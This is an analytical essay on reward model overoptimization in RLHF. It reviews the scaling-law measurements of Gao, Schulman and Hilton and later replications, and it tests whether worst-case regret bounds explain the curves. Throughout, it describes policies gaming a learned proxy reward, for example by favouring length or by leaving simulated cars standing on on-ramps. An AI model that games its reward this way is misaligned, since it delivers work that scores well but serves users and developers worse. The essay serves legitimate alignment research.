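# Do worst-case misspecification lower bounds explain reward model overoptimization?

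## What is reward model overoptimization, and what has been measured?

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that occurs when developers train a language model to raise the score that a second, learned model gives its answers. The score keeps rising, but the true quality of the answers rises only for a while, then levels off or falls. Researchers treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and often call it reward hacking, which is a broader term. The learned score is called the *proxy reward*, and true quality is called the *gold reward*. In the strict sense, overoptimization begins where a further gain in proxy reward lowers the gold reward.

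*Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on training from human feedback, distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. Overoptimization raises the score on fresh prompts too, but the score only imperfectly measures what people want.

### From preferences to an optimised policy

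Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning such a distribution is a policy, and the starting model is the *reference policy*, π_ref. The rest of the pipeline has a standard form, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, set out. Developers draw two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which one is better. After collecting many such pairs they assume that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has an unobserved reward r(x, y) and only the difference between two rewards matters:

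P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The person is equally likely to pick either response if the two rewards are equal, and has a 73% chance of picking the higher-reward response if the rewards differ by one. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the data determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt.

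The reward model is a language model that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), where r̂ is the learned reward, y_w the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. This loss includes only responses that someone compared, so the reward for any other response depends on how the network extrapolates.

Developers then use the learned reward in one of two main ways. *Best-of-N* sampling leaves the language model alone: it draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model, with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) that makes high-scoring responses more likely. Since a policy that drifts far from its starting point tends to degenerate, the usual objective subtracts a penalty:

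maximise E[r̂(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The *KL divergence* is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as the new one concentrates on responses that the old one rarely gave. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers write β for it, but β also names a fitted coefficient in the measurements of overoptimization.)

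This objective has an exact solution, the *tilted policy*:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for r̂ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_λ). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and vanishes only when π equals π_λ, so no other policy does as well. The formula also shows how the penalty works. With λ = 1, a response that scores two points above another gains a factor of e², about 7, in relative probability. Halve λ and the factor becomes e⁴, about 55. A weak penalty therefore hands most of the probability to whatever the reward model scores highest, whether or not the score is right. A real training run only approximates the tilted policy.

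Best-of-N has no penalty to set, and N determines how far it moves from the reference policy. If no two responses tie, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N; ties make it somewhat smaller. The divergence is about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000. Because it grows logarithmically, each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

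To draw a curve of true quality against optimisation, one needs gold rewards for a great many responses at many distances from the reference policy, and human judgement at that volume is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the cost by replacing the humans. Their gold reward was the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. In each pair the response with the higher gold score always won, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers held out 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (Two still smaller proxies scored near chance, and they dropped them.)

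The gold model is larger than the proxies by design. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same setup, explains that human preferences are presumably too complex for any finite network to capture, and that making the proxy smaller than the gold model imitates this gap.

In the main runs, the team optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N and PPO. They set the KL penalty to zero in the main PPO runs, so only the length of training and PPO's own limit on the size of each update constrained the policy. Runs with an explicit penalty behaved like runs that had stopped early. The team normalised the gold reward to have mean zero and variance one under the starting policy. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

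One of their prompts was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-N picked these answers as N grew:

| N | Answer picked | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
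| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Selection picks the right answer at N = 10, but at larger N it picks a worse one that the proxy scores higher. After that, the gold reward fluctuates with no clear trend, since this is a single question. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. In the last row, the gold model wrongly scores the pothole above the sponge. It stands in for human judgement and has faults of its own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this when they note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

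For the averages they found two formulas. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Then the gold reward R follows

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive numbers that they fitted separately for the two methods. In terms of the KL divergence the best-of-N formula is α√KL − β·KL, so the benefit grows with the square root of the distance and the harm grows in proportion to it. The harm has to win in the end. A little calculus puts the peak at d = α/2β, with height α²/4β, and brings the gold reward back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and takes about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence to lose everything it had gained. Both curves then go down without limit.

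The researchers chose these formulas by trying several shapes and keeping the ones that fitted and extrapolated best, not by deriving them from a theory of reward-model error. They concede that the reinforcement-learning formula is probably wrong near the origin, where its slope is infinite. The proxy's own scores grew roughly in proportion to d, but no simple formula predicted them well at larger distances.

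The most persuasive result in the study is a successful prediction, because a curve chosen after seeing the data can fit almost anything. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the gold rewards fell close to the extrapolated curve. The reinforcement-learning formula also extrapolated from small distances to larger ones, but they had chosen it after seeing all the data.

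An explanation of overoptimization should account for several regularities in the curves as well as for the hump. The coefficient β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's number of parameters. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α could stay constant across all proxy sizes, so a larger reward model helped only by lowering β. The early climb looked the same, but the decline came later. More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular.

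Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started out better and had less to gain, but the two policies' gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards. This is surprising because a more capable model might be expected to exploit a reward model's flaws sooner. The result is only suggestive, because the study tested just two sizes.

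Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. Best-of-N searches close to the reference policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last, and a policy can drift in ways that change neither the proxy nor the gold reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a good measure of optimisation within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. This is a difficulty for any theory that predicts the loss in gold reward from KL divergence alone.

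Gao and colleagues suggested that as optimisation proceeds, the responses move away from those the proxy was trained on, and the link between proxy and gold reward weakens. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They expected such failures to be mostly responsible for the β term, since a simple model of random noise in the proxy did not by itself produce a decline in gold reward.

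### The same shape without a separate reward model

In 2023 many developers began to skip the reward model and use direct alignment algorithms, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known. These algorithms invert the formula for the tilted policy. If the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward, then the reward equals λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself, which ordinary supervised training can minimise. The constant cancels because the loss depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

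Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the hump still appears after this change. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. With all three methods, this win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. With weak penalties, most models performed best after a quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse.

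The 2022 reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore confirms that win rates rise and then fall, but it does not distinguish between the two formulas.

Model size had a strong effect. The 1B model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the 6.9B model held up better and, under IPO, showed little or no decline. In a direct alignment algorithm, the policy and the reward model are the same network, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, for which the results of Gao and colleagues would predict a smaller β. The effect of model size therefore need not conflict with the earlier finding on policy size.

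Rafailov and colleagues attributed the decline to how loosely preference data constrain the trained policy. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, and the dataset might contain two contradictory comparisons, each preferring a different one of the first two responses. If the reference policy gives those two equal probability, any trained policy that also does so minimizes the DPO loss. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy splits its probability between those two or moves nearly all of it to the third response, which is absent from the data. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so this kind of drift is always possible. In a toy task with one preference pair, all three algorithms put substantial probability on responses outside the data.

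### Replications, and cases without a decline

The hump has appeared repeatedly with other models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces it with Meta's OPT family. Over 15 epochs of PPO against a 1.3B proxy, the reward from a 6.7B gold model rose and then fell. In an experiment that Lambert recounts, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) started from human labels instead. They split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first model while tracking its score on the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This test misses errors that both reward models share, so it probably understates the problem.

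Retraining the reward model during policy training reduces overoptimization. Gao and colleagues derived from their formula that splitting a total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained proxy, should add βd log k to the final gold reward, if α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up. Each additional round would then add less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations that loosely fit this pattern. Overoptimization decreased over successive rounds but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

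Evidence from 2026, with current reward models, is more mixed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested best-of-N sampling on two small Gemma models from Google, with N up to 405, a KL divergence of about 5 nats. Of the three reward models tested, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen responses the highest proxy rewards, but those responses earned the lowest gold rewards. This gap between proxy and gold rewards is weaker evidence of overoptimization than a decline in gold reward would be.

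In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) rebuilt the 2022 setup on a larger scale. They used a 70B gold model, Qwen3 proxies of 0.6B to 4B, and 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, enough to take best-of-N to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They also approximated the tilted policy directly by reweighting the sampled responses with the exponential of their proxy rewards. They focused on how high the gold reward rises before it stalls and how that height depends on the amount of preference data, so the study provides less evidence about how steeply the reward falls afterwards.

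*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case in which gold reward did not collapse. Wang, Du and colleagues trained small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 policies by reinforcement learning against proxies of nearly equal accuracy, with a KL penalty of 0.005. They used the average of two 8B reward models as the gold reward, and checked it against language models from an unrelated family, which agreed with it on about 86% of pairs. Proxy reward rose throughout the 600 training steps, while gold reward rose and then flattened. In one run gold reward peaked at step 370, and the drop after that was too small to distinguish from zero. Across all the main runs, gold reward ended between 0 and 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

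Wang and colleagues found that, at the last step, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy. The two rewards diverged about as one would expect, yet true quality did not fall by much. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with limiting the fall. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. A single exploratory run with a penalty of 0.001 lost 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 in single runs with stronger penalties, but 0.067 is within the range of the main runs.

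*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) does report a sizeable decline. A generative reward model reads two responses and writes a verdict instead of outputting a number. The team trained Qwen3 models to judge short stories, some answering at once and others reasoning first. They then used the verdicts to train policies with an online version of DPO, which draws fresh responses from the policy as it changes. A 32B judge trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold standard. Across eight matched settings, policies trained with judges that answered at once lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, while those trained with reasoning judges lost 130. On the usual Elo scale, a 60-point lead means winning about 59% of comparisons, and a 130-point lead about 68%.

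Part of that loss must be an artefact, because the highest of about 47 noisy readings will lie above the last one even if the underlying curve is flat. Wang and colleagues avoided this bias by smoothing their curves first. But noise can hardly explain the worst cases. One 4B policy under a 4B reasoning judge fell from 803 points to 501.

In this study, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than the judges that answered at once, at every size, yet policies trained against them had a lower peak in seven of the eight settings. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore not enough to establish how well it withstands optimisation. Policy size, which had hardly mattered in 2022, also seemed to matter here. Against a 4B reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4B policy at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about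 step 130. Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. But in the 2022 runs the larger policy covered less KL distance per step, which counts against explaining the earlier peaks by larger policies moving further with each step. Under the judges that answered at once, larger policies simply did better, so the effect of policy size remains unsettled.

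*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works out how the expected gold reward can change as best-of-N and similar methods select harder. It can rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, depending on how the gold reward varies with the proxy reward among the reference policy's responses. Because a rise followed by a fall is not mathematically necessary, an explanation of overoptimization has to cover why reward models so often produce that pattern, and why the fall is steep in some experiments and barely visible in others.

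### The explanation in dispute

Rafailov and colleagues describe two standard explanations for the fall in gold reward. One is that the reward model inaccurately scores responses unlike any it trained on, and the other is that it has learned a spurious correlate of quality. Lambert says which errors in training cause the fall is an open question.

Theorists have proved that a reward model with a small average error on the reference policy's responses can, in the worst case, cause a much larger loss of gold reward once a policy optimizes against it. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) summarizes one such result, that with a fixed error in the reward model, best-of-N overoptimizes when N is large. Some authors present these theorems as the explanation of the measured curves, but there are three objections. First, a worst-case lower bound proves only that some problem within stated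 limits forces the loss, and a problem built for a proof may not resemble anything that arises in ordinary training. Second, the errors of real reward models have structure, such as a bonus for length or formatting, and may not inflate the scores of terrible responses in the way the proofs require. Third, policies trained with a KL penalty may rarely produce the responses on which the bounds depend, in which case the theorems could be true but have little to do with the curves.

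## Do the bounds predict the size and shape of the measured curves?

Two papers with the same first author make the most direct claims that theory explains overoptimization. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) offers "theoretical insight into the source of" the measured declines in quality, which it attributes to preference data that don't cover the responses a policy drifts towards. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports that best-of-N accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose and then dipped as N grew, and states that its theory had predicted this.

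The theory concerns a reward model with mean squared error ε² on responses drawn from the reference policy. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for every N, there is a problem where the gold reward of best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy's by roughly √(N·ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. This shortfall is called the *regret*.

To "predict" the dip could mean showing that a decline is possible. The theorem does that, but the experiments already had. It could also mean showing that we should expect a decline from the kind of reward models people train, which a worst-case theorem can't establish by itself. Most ambitiously, it could mean predicting the size of the loss and how it grows with optimisation. This is the easiest reading to check, because the predictions can be compared with the measured curves.

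Neither paper quite claims that its bounds predict the size and shape of the measured curves. Huang, Zhan and colleagues say that how much degradation occurs also depends on the training objective and the optimisation landscape, and that they address only the statistical part of the problem. Huang, Block and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's faults, so their bounds "may be conservative". One can calculate how conservative they are.

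### A ceiling on the gap between proxy and gold reward

Fix a prompt and write Δ = r̂ − r for the reward model's error on a response. The average of Δ² over the reference policy's responses is ε². To find the average error over the optimised policy's responses, reweight the reference policy's responses by the ratio π/π_ref:

E_π[Δ] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · Δ] ≤ √( E_ref[(π/π_ref)²] · E_ref[Δ²] ) = √(C · ε²)

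The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the square root of the product of the factors' average squares. C is the *coverage coefficient*, the average of π/π_ref over responses drawn from π. This equals the average of (π/π_ref)² over responses drawn from π_ref. C is 1 when the two policies are the same and grows as π concentrates on responses that π_ref rarely gives.

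The left-hand side is the average proxy reward under π minus the average gold reward under π, so the inequality bounds the gap between the two curves in an overoptimization plot. It also implies that if the optimised policy earns at least as much proxy reward as the comparison policy, its regret can't exceed the sum of the average absolute errors under the two policies.

For best-of-N the coefficient has a simple form. Rank the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and let u be a response's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If no two responses tie, the chance that all N draws fall below u is u^N, so the winner has density N·u^(N−1) relative to the reference policy. The average of the square of that density is

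C = ∫₀¹ N² u^(2N−2) du = N² / (2N − 1),

or about N/2. The ceiling is then about √(N·ε²/2), which grows with N at the same rate as the regret in the theorem.

Suppose the gold reward has a standard normal distribution over the reference policy's responses and the mean squared error is 0.064, so a typical error is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors are Gaussian noise, independent of the gold reward, the reward model is excellent and ranks 92% of random pairs correctly. Noise contributes 0.064 of the proxy's total variance of 1.064, so about 6% of the selected response's lead in proxy reward is noise and the rest is gold reward.

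| N | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Ceiling on the gap | Gap with independent Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 0.58 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 50 | 1.8 | 0.156 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 500 | 5.7 | 0.201 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 30,000 | 44 | 0.265 |

The ceiling is 28 times the Gaussian gap at N = 1,000 and 165 times at N = 60,000. Both columns describe reward models with the same mean squared error, so that error alone is not enough to predict whether the gap at N = 60,000 will be a quarter of a standard deviation or 44 standard deviations.

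The upper figures also exceed any possible loss of gold reward. A proxy that ranked responses exactly backwards would make best-of-N return the worst of its N draws, which on average lies 3.2 standard deviations below the reference policy's mean at N = 1,000 and 4.3 below at N = 60,000. A gap of 44 could arise only if the proxy gave extremely high scores to the responses it ranked highest. A large gap can also occur without making selection worse. Suppose the proxy is 1.253 times the gold reward. Its mean squared error is again 0.064, and its gap at N = 1,000 is 0.82, four times the gap from Gaussian noise. Yet it ranks every pair of responses correctly, so best-of-N picks the same response as it would with the gold reward.

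When rewards have a limited range, as in both papers' theorems, the ceiling stops being informative quite early. If gold and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the gap between them can't exceed 1 under any policy. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the Cauchy–Schwarz ceiling passes 1 at about N = 200, or 4.3 nats, so it rules out nothing beyond that point. Gao and colleagues measured best-of-N up to 10 nats.

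### Exponential growth against a linear loss

The ceiling also grows too fast with KL divergence to match the shape of the measured curves. The KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − 1, so a ceiling proportional to √N grows as e^(KL/2), or 65% per nat. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, α√KL − β·KL, the loss term β·KL grows only linearly. Between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000, the ceiling grows by a factor of 7.7 and the fitted loss term by a factor of 1.7.

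This comparison is slightly unfair because the full gap between proxy and gold reward is β·KL plus whatever the proxy gains beyond α√KL. But the proxy's scores grew only about as fast as √KL in those experiments, so nothing in the measured gap looks exponential.

No single reward model can follow the shape of the ceiling over the whole range of N, even while staying well below it. Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality only if the error is proportional to π/π_ref, which for best-of-N means proportional to u^(N−1), so the required error changes with N. At N = 1,000, such an error is practically zero for 99% of responses and rises to 11 standard deviations at the top of the proxy's ranking. If that error stays fixed while N changes, the gap is 11.3·N/(N + 999). At N = 10 the gap is 0.11, well below the ceiling of 0.58. At N = 60,000 it has levelled off at 11, against a ceiling of 44. Reaching the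 ceiling there would require a different reward model, one that overrates its top-ranked responses by nearly 88 standard deviations.

The ceiling is thus an envelope over many reward models, each of which comes close to it near one value of N. For any fixed reward model with a finite mean squared error, the gap divided by √N tends to zero as N grows. The lower bound of Huang, Block and colleagues has the same structure: for any N, there is a problem with large regret. That problem may change with N, whereas a measured curve holds the problem fixed and varies N. They describe the theorem as showing that regret grows with N, which is a stronger claim than its wording supports.

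*Privacy Without Regret* (2026), which proposes a privacy-preserving variant of best-of-N, cites the √(N·ε²) result as the regret that best-of-N incurs, without saying that it is a worst case. It then assumes Gaussian reward errors in its own analysis of reward hacking, which is inconsistent with regret growing as √N. If errors are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the largest of N errors averages at most s√(2 log N), so the error that best-of-N selects can't average more than that. For s² = 0.064 and N = 60,000, the limit is about 1.2. It holds even if the errors depend on the gold reward. An entropy inequality that Aouad and colleagues use for another purpose extends the result to every policy, with a limit of s√(2·KL). So the exponential growth comes from allowing any error with a given mean square, including errors that are zero almost everywhere and very large in a few places.

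### What determines the curve

For the tilted policy, one can calculate the slope of the gold-reward curve exactly. Write η = 1/λ for the inverse of the penalty strength, so that π_η is proportional to π_ref·exp(η·r̂) and a larger η means harder optimisation. Differentiating the logarithm of this policy with respect to η gives r̂ minus its current average, and therefore

d/dη E[r] = E[ r · (r̂ − E[r̂]) ] = Cov(r, r̂),

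where the averages and the covariance are over responses from the current policy, π_η. The same calculation with r̂ in place of r gives the variance of the proxy reward, which is never negative. This is why the proxy curve never turns down. Dividing one slope by the other gives the change in gold reward per unit of proxy reward:

Cov(r, r̂) / Var(r̂).

This is the slope of the line that best predicts gold reward from proxy reward across the current policy's responses. Overoptimization in the strict sense begins when this slope turns negative. With many prompts, one calculates the covariance within each prompt and then averages across prompts. For PPO, the formula is a guide but does not hold exactly.

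A small mean squared error does guarantee the first part of the hump. At η = 0 the covariance under the reference policy is at least σ(σ − ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. This bound is positive when the typical error ε is smaller than σ, so the gold reward must then rise at first. In the numerical example the covariance starts at 0.75 or more, whatever form the errors take.

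No similar result holds as η grows, because the policy moves to responses that contributed almost nothing to the original average, and the covariance among those responses can have either sign. With independent Gaussian noise, the slope stays at 1/1.064, or 0.94, however large η gets, so such noise alone can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which the correlation breaks down in this way. A policy that hacks its reward leaves cars standing indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, something human drivers hardly ever do, so the proxy had looked sound when judged on ordinary driving. The paper goes on to prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves the true reward, given the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward under the base policy. For single responses, with both rewards measured in standard deviations,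 the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives

gain in gold ≥ [ gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)(C − 1)) ] / ρ.

In the running example, where ρ is 0.97, the guaranteed gain from best-of-N rises to about 1.2 standard deviations at around N = 25, then falls to zero at about N = 270. The gold reward need not follow this curve, even though it resembles an overoptimization curve. If the errors are independent Gaussian noise, the gold reward is 1.9 at N = 25 and 3.1 at N = 1,000, and it never stops rising. The guaranteed gain falls because the policy moves away from the distribution of responses on which ρ was measured.

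Best-of-N has an equally direct formula. Let m(u) be the average gold reward of the reference policy's responses at position u in the proxy's ranking. Since the winner has density N·u^(N−1), the expected gold reward is

G(N) = ∫₀¹ m(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

Each point on the curve is a weighted average of m, and the weight moves towards the top of the ranking as N grows. At N = 1,000, about 63% of the weight falls on the top 0.1% of responses. Best-of-N can therefore get worse as N grows only if m decreases somewhere in the ranking, meaning that responses with higher proxy rewards are worse on average there. For the decline to persist at large N, m must decrease near the top.

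Mean squared error doesn't determine whether this happens. It averages over the whole ranking, so the top thousandth of responses contributes very little unless the errors there are huge. It also counts harmless faults, such as the stretched scale in the earlier example, and the scatter of gold rewards among responses with the same proxy score, which m averages out. A reward model whose m falls in the last thousandth can therefore have a much smaller mean squared error than one whose m rises all the way.

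*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses the same density and claims that G can turn at most once for any gold reward with a limited range, but m(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which stays between 0 and 1, is a counterexample. The integral gives G = 0.42 at N = 1, 0.55 at N = 4, 0.45 at N = 25 and 0.58 at N = 100, so the gold reward rises, falls and rises again. The claim does hold when m itself turns at most once. The single hump therefore depends on the shape of m, which has to be found by measuring reward models.

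The quantile formula also shows what the fitted curve of Gao and colleagues implies about their reward models. The quantity L = log(1/(1 − u)) measures how rare a high-ranking response is. It is 2.3 at the edge of the top tenth and 6.9 at the edge of the top thousandth. The average of L under best-of-N is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which exceeds the KL divergence by a nearly constant 1.6. So if m contains a term −β·L, the resulting loss is β·KL, apart from a constant. This term lowers the average gold reward by a further 2.3β each time responses become ten times rarer in the proxy's ranking. This steady decline is very different from the sudden spike that would reach the ceiling. Explaining the curve would require deriving the decline from the way reward models learn, which a bound on mean squared error doesn't do.

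### Regret bounds that point in different directions

Huang, Block and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the regret of best-of-N, which has two terms. One falls in proportion to 1/N, because more draws make it more likely that a good response is among them. The other is √(N·ε²) again. As N grows, the sum falls and then rises, with its minimum at an N proportional to ε^(−2/3) if everything else stays fixed. If the measured peak followed the same rule, halving the typical error would move it outwards by about half a nat. That would be a prediction about the curve's shape, but the N that minimizes the bound can be far from the N that is actually best, as the example with ρ = 0.97 shows.

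*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* proves a limit on the same quantity that moves the other way. It replaces the mean squared error with the largest error on any response, and it has the form

regret ≤ e_max · (√C_proxy + √C_gold) + 2R·√( ½ log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/N) ).

Here e_max is the largest error, R is the maximum reward, and C_proxy and C_gold are one divided by the reference policy's probability of giving a response with the highest possible proxy and gold reward, respectively. N appears only in the second term, which shrinks to zero as N grows, so the bound falls towards a constant. Anyone who read the bound as a prediction would expect no decline in gold reward.

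The two results are compatible, since two upper limits on the same quantity can both be correct. But they show that the shape of a regret bound depends on the measure of error used, so a resemblance between a bound and a measured curve is weak evidence that the bound explains the curve.

The floor is also much higher than it needs to be. If no error exceeds e_max, the average error under any policy can't exceed it either, so the regret at very large N is at most 2·e_max, with no coverage factors. Those factors can be very large for language models. A particular response of a hundred tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and the square root of its coverage factor is about 10¹⁵. The 2·e_max limit shows that a reward model with small errors on every response can't cause a large loss, however hard one optimises. A large loss therefore needs errors that are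 much bigger on some responses than on average.

The same paper analyses *soft best-of-N*, which samples one of the N responses with probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times the proxy reward. A small constant makes the choice nearly uniform, and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-N. In the regret bound, the error term, which lies between the mean squared error and the largest squared error, grows with the constant, while another term shrinks. An intermediate constant can therefore give the best guarantee. Any hump here appears as the constant varies with N fixed.

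This paper also uses "overoptimization" for any case where the reward model has some error, so its results about overoptimization need not concern a decline in performance. In its experiment, the researchers sampled from a 1B OLMo 2 model on prompts meant to elicit harmful answers and used a language model to judge true quality. Performance did decline at large N with the weaker of the two reward models they compared, but not with the stronger.

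Huang, Block and colleagues found a similar pattern in the experiments behind their claim of a successful prediction. They tried four reward models and drew up to 8,192 responses per question. On grade-school mathematics, best-of-N with the weakest reward model (1.4 billion parameters) ended 3% to 12% below the base model's accuracy, in relative terms, for all four base models they tabulated. With each of the other three reward models, it ended above the base model's accuracy, by as much as 64% for Mistral 7B. Some of the curves rose throughout. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the responses in those cases were more like the reward model's training data.

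The theory is consistent with both outcomes but doesn't predict which will occur. In this test, an answer's gold reward is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the coverage coefficient at N = 8,192 is about 4,096. The ceiling is therefore below 1 only if the reward model's typical error is under 0.016, and none of the four reward models seems nearly that accurate. So the bounds are loosest where the dips occurred, and Huang, Block and colleagues confirmed only that best-of-N can get worse with a poor reward model.

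The rising half of the curve has a much better theory. Aouad and colleagues model optimisation as a choice among responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. They use the entropy inequality mentioned earlier, which states that for any function f, the average of f under π is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under π_ref. Setting f equal to t times the gold reward's excess over its mean, and choosing the best t, gives

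gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2·KL).

This limit has the same square-root form as the rise that Gao and colleagues fitted. At N = 1,000 it is 3.4 standard deviations, only slightly above the 3.2 that best-of-N achieves with a perfect proxy. The full result adds a second limit, set by the amount of preference data, and the smaller of the two applies. The same paper's scaling law fits the measured gains with an R² of 97% to 99%, though this was mainly a test of how the gain depends on the data.

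Unlike the Cauchy–Schwarz ceiling, this model doesn't assume a worst case. It gets the size and shape of the climb roughly right, but it doesn't predict the fall. Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable proxy, trained on well-chosen comparisons, keeps the gold reward within a constant factor of the limit however large the divergence becomes, so the predicted curve climbs and then levels off. The linear loss in the 2022 measurements was fitted to the data and still has no derivation.

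## Does the loss still occur when errors arise by chance?

Huang, Block and colleagues prove their lower bound by first fixing N, which sets how strongly best-of-N selects, and then acting as an adversary who constructs a reward model whose errors fall on the responses favoured at that N. In practice, training produces a reward model's errors before anyone optimises against it, and nothing in training directs those errors towards the responses that a later policy will favour. Worst cases can also be very unrepresentative. For example, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for allocating scarce resources, takes exponentially long on inputs constructed to make it slow but is fast on almost all inputs that arise in practice.

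The algebra of the ceiling seems to support this objection. The average gap between proxy and gold reward is E_ref[(π/π_ref)·Δ], where Δ is the reward model's error. If someone fixed the policy first and then assigned mean-zero errors to the responses at random, the expected gap would be zero however large the coverage coefficient, and a gap near the ceiling would be extremely unlikely.

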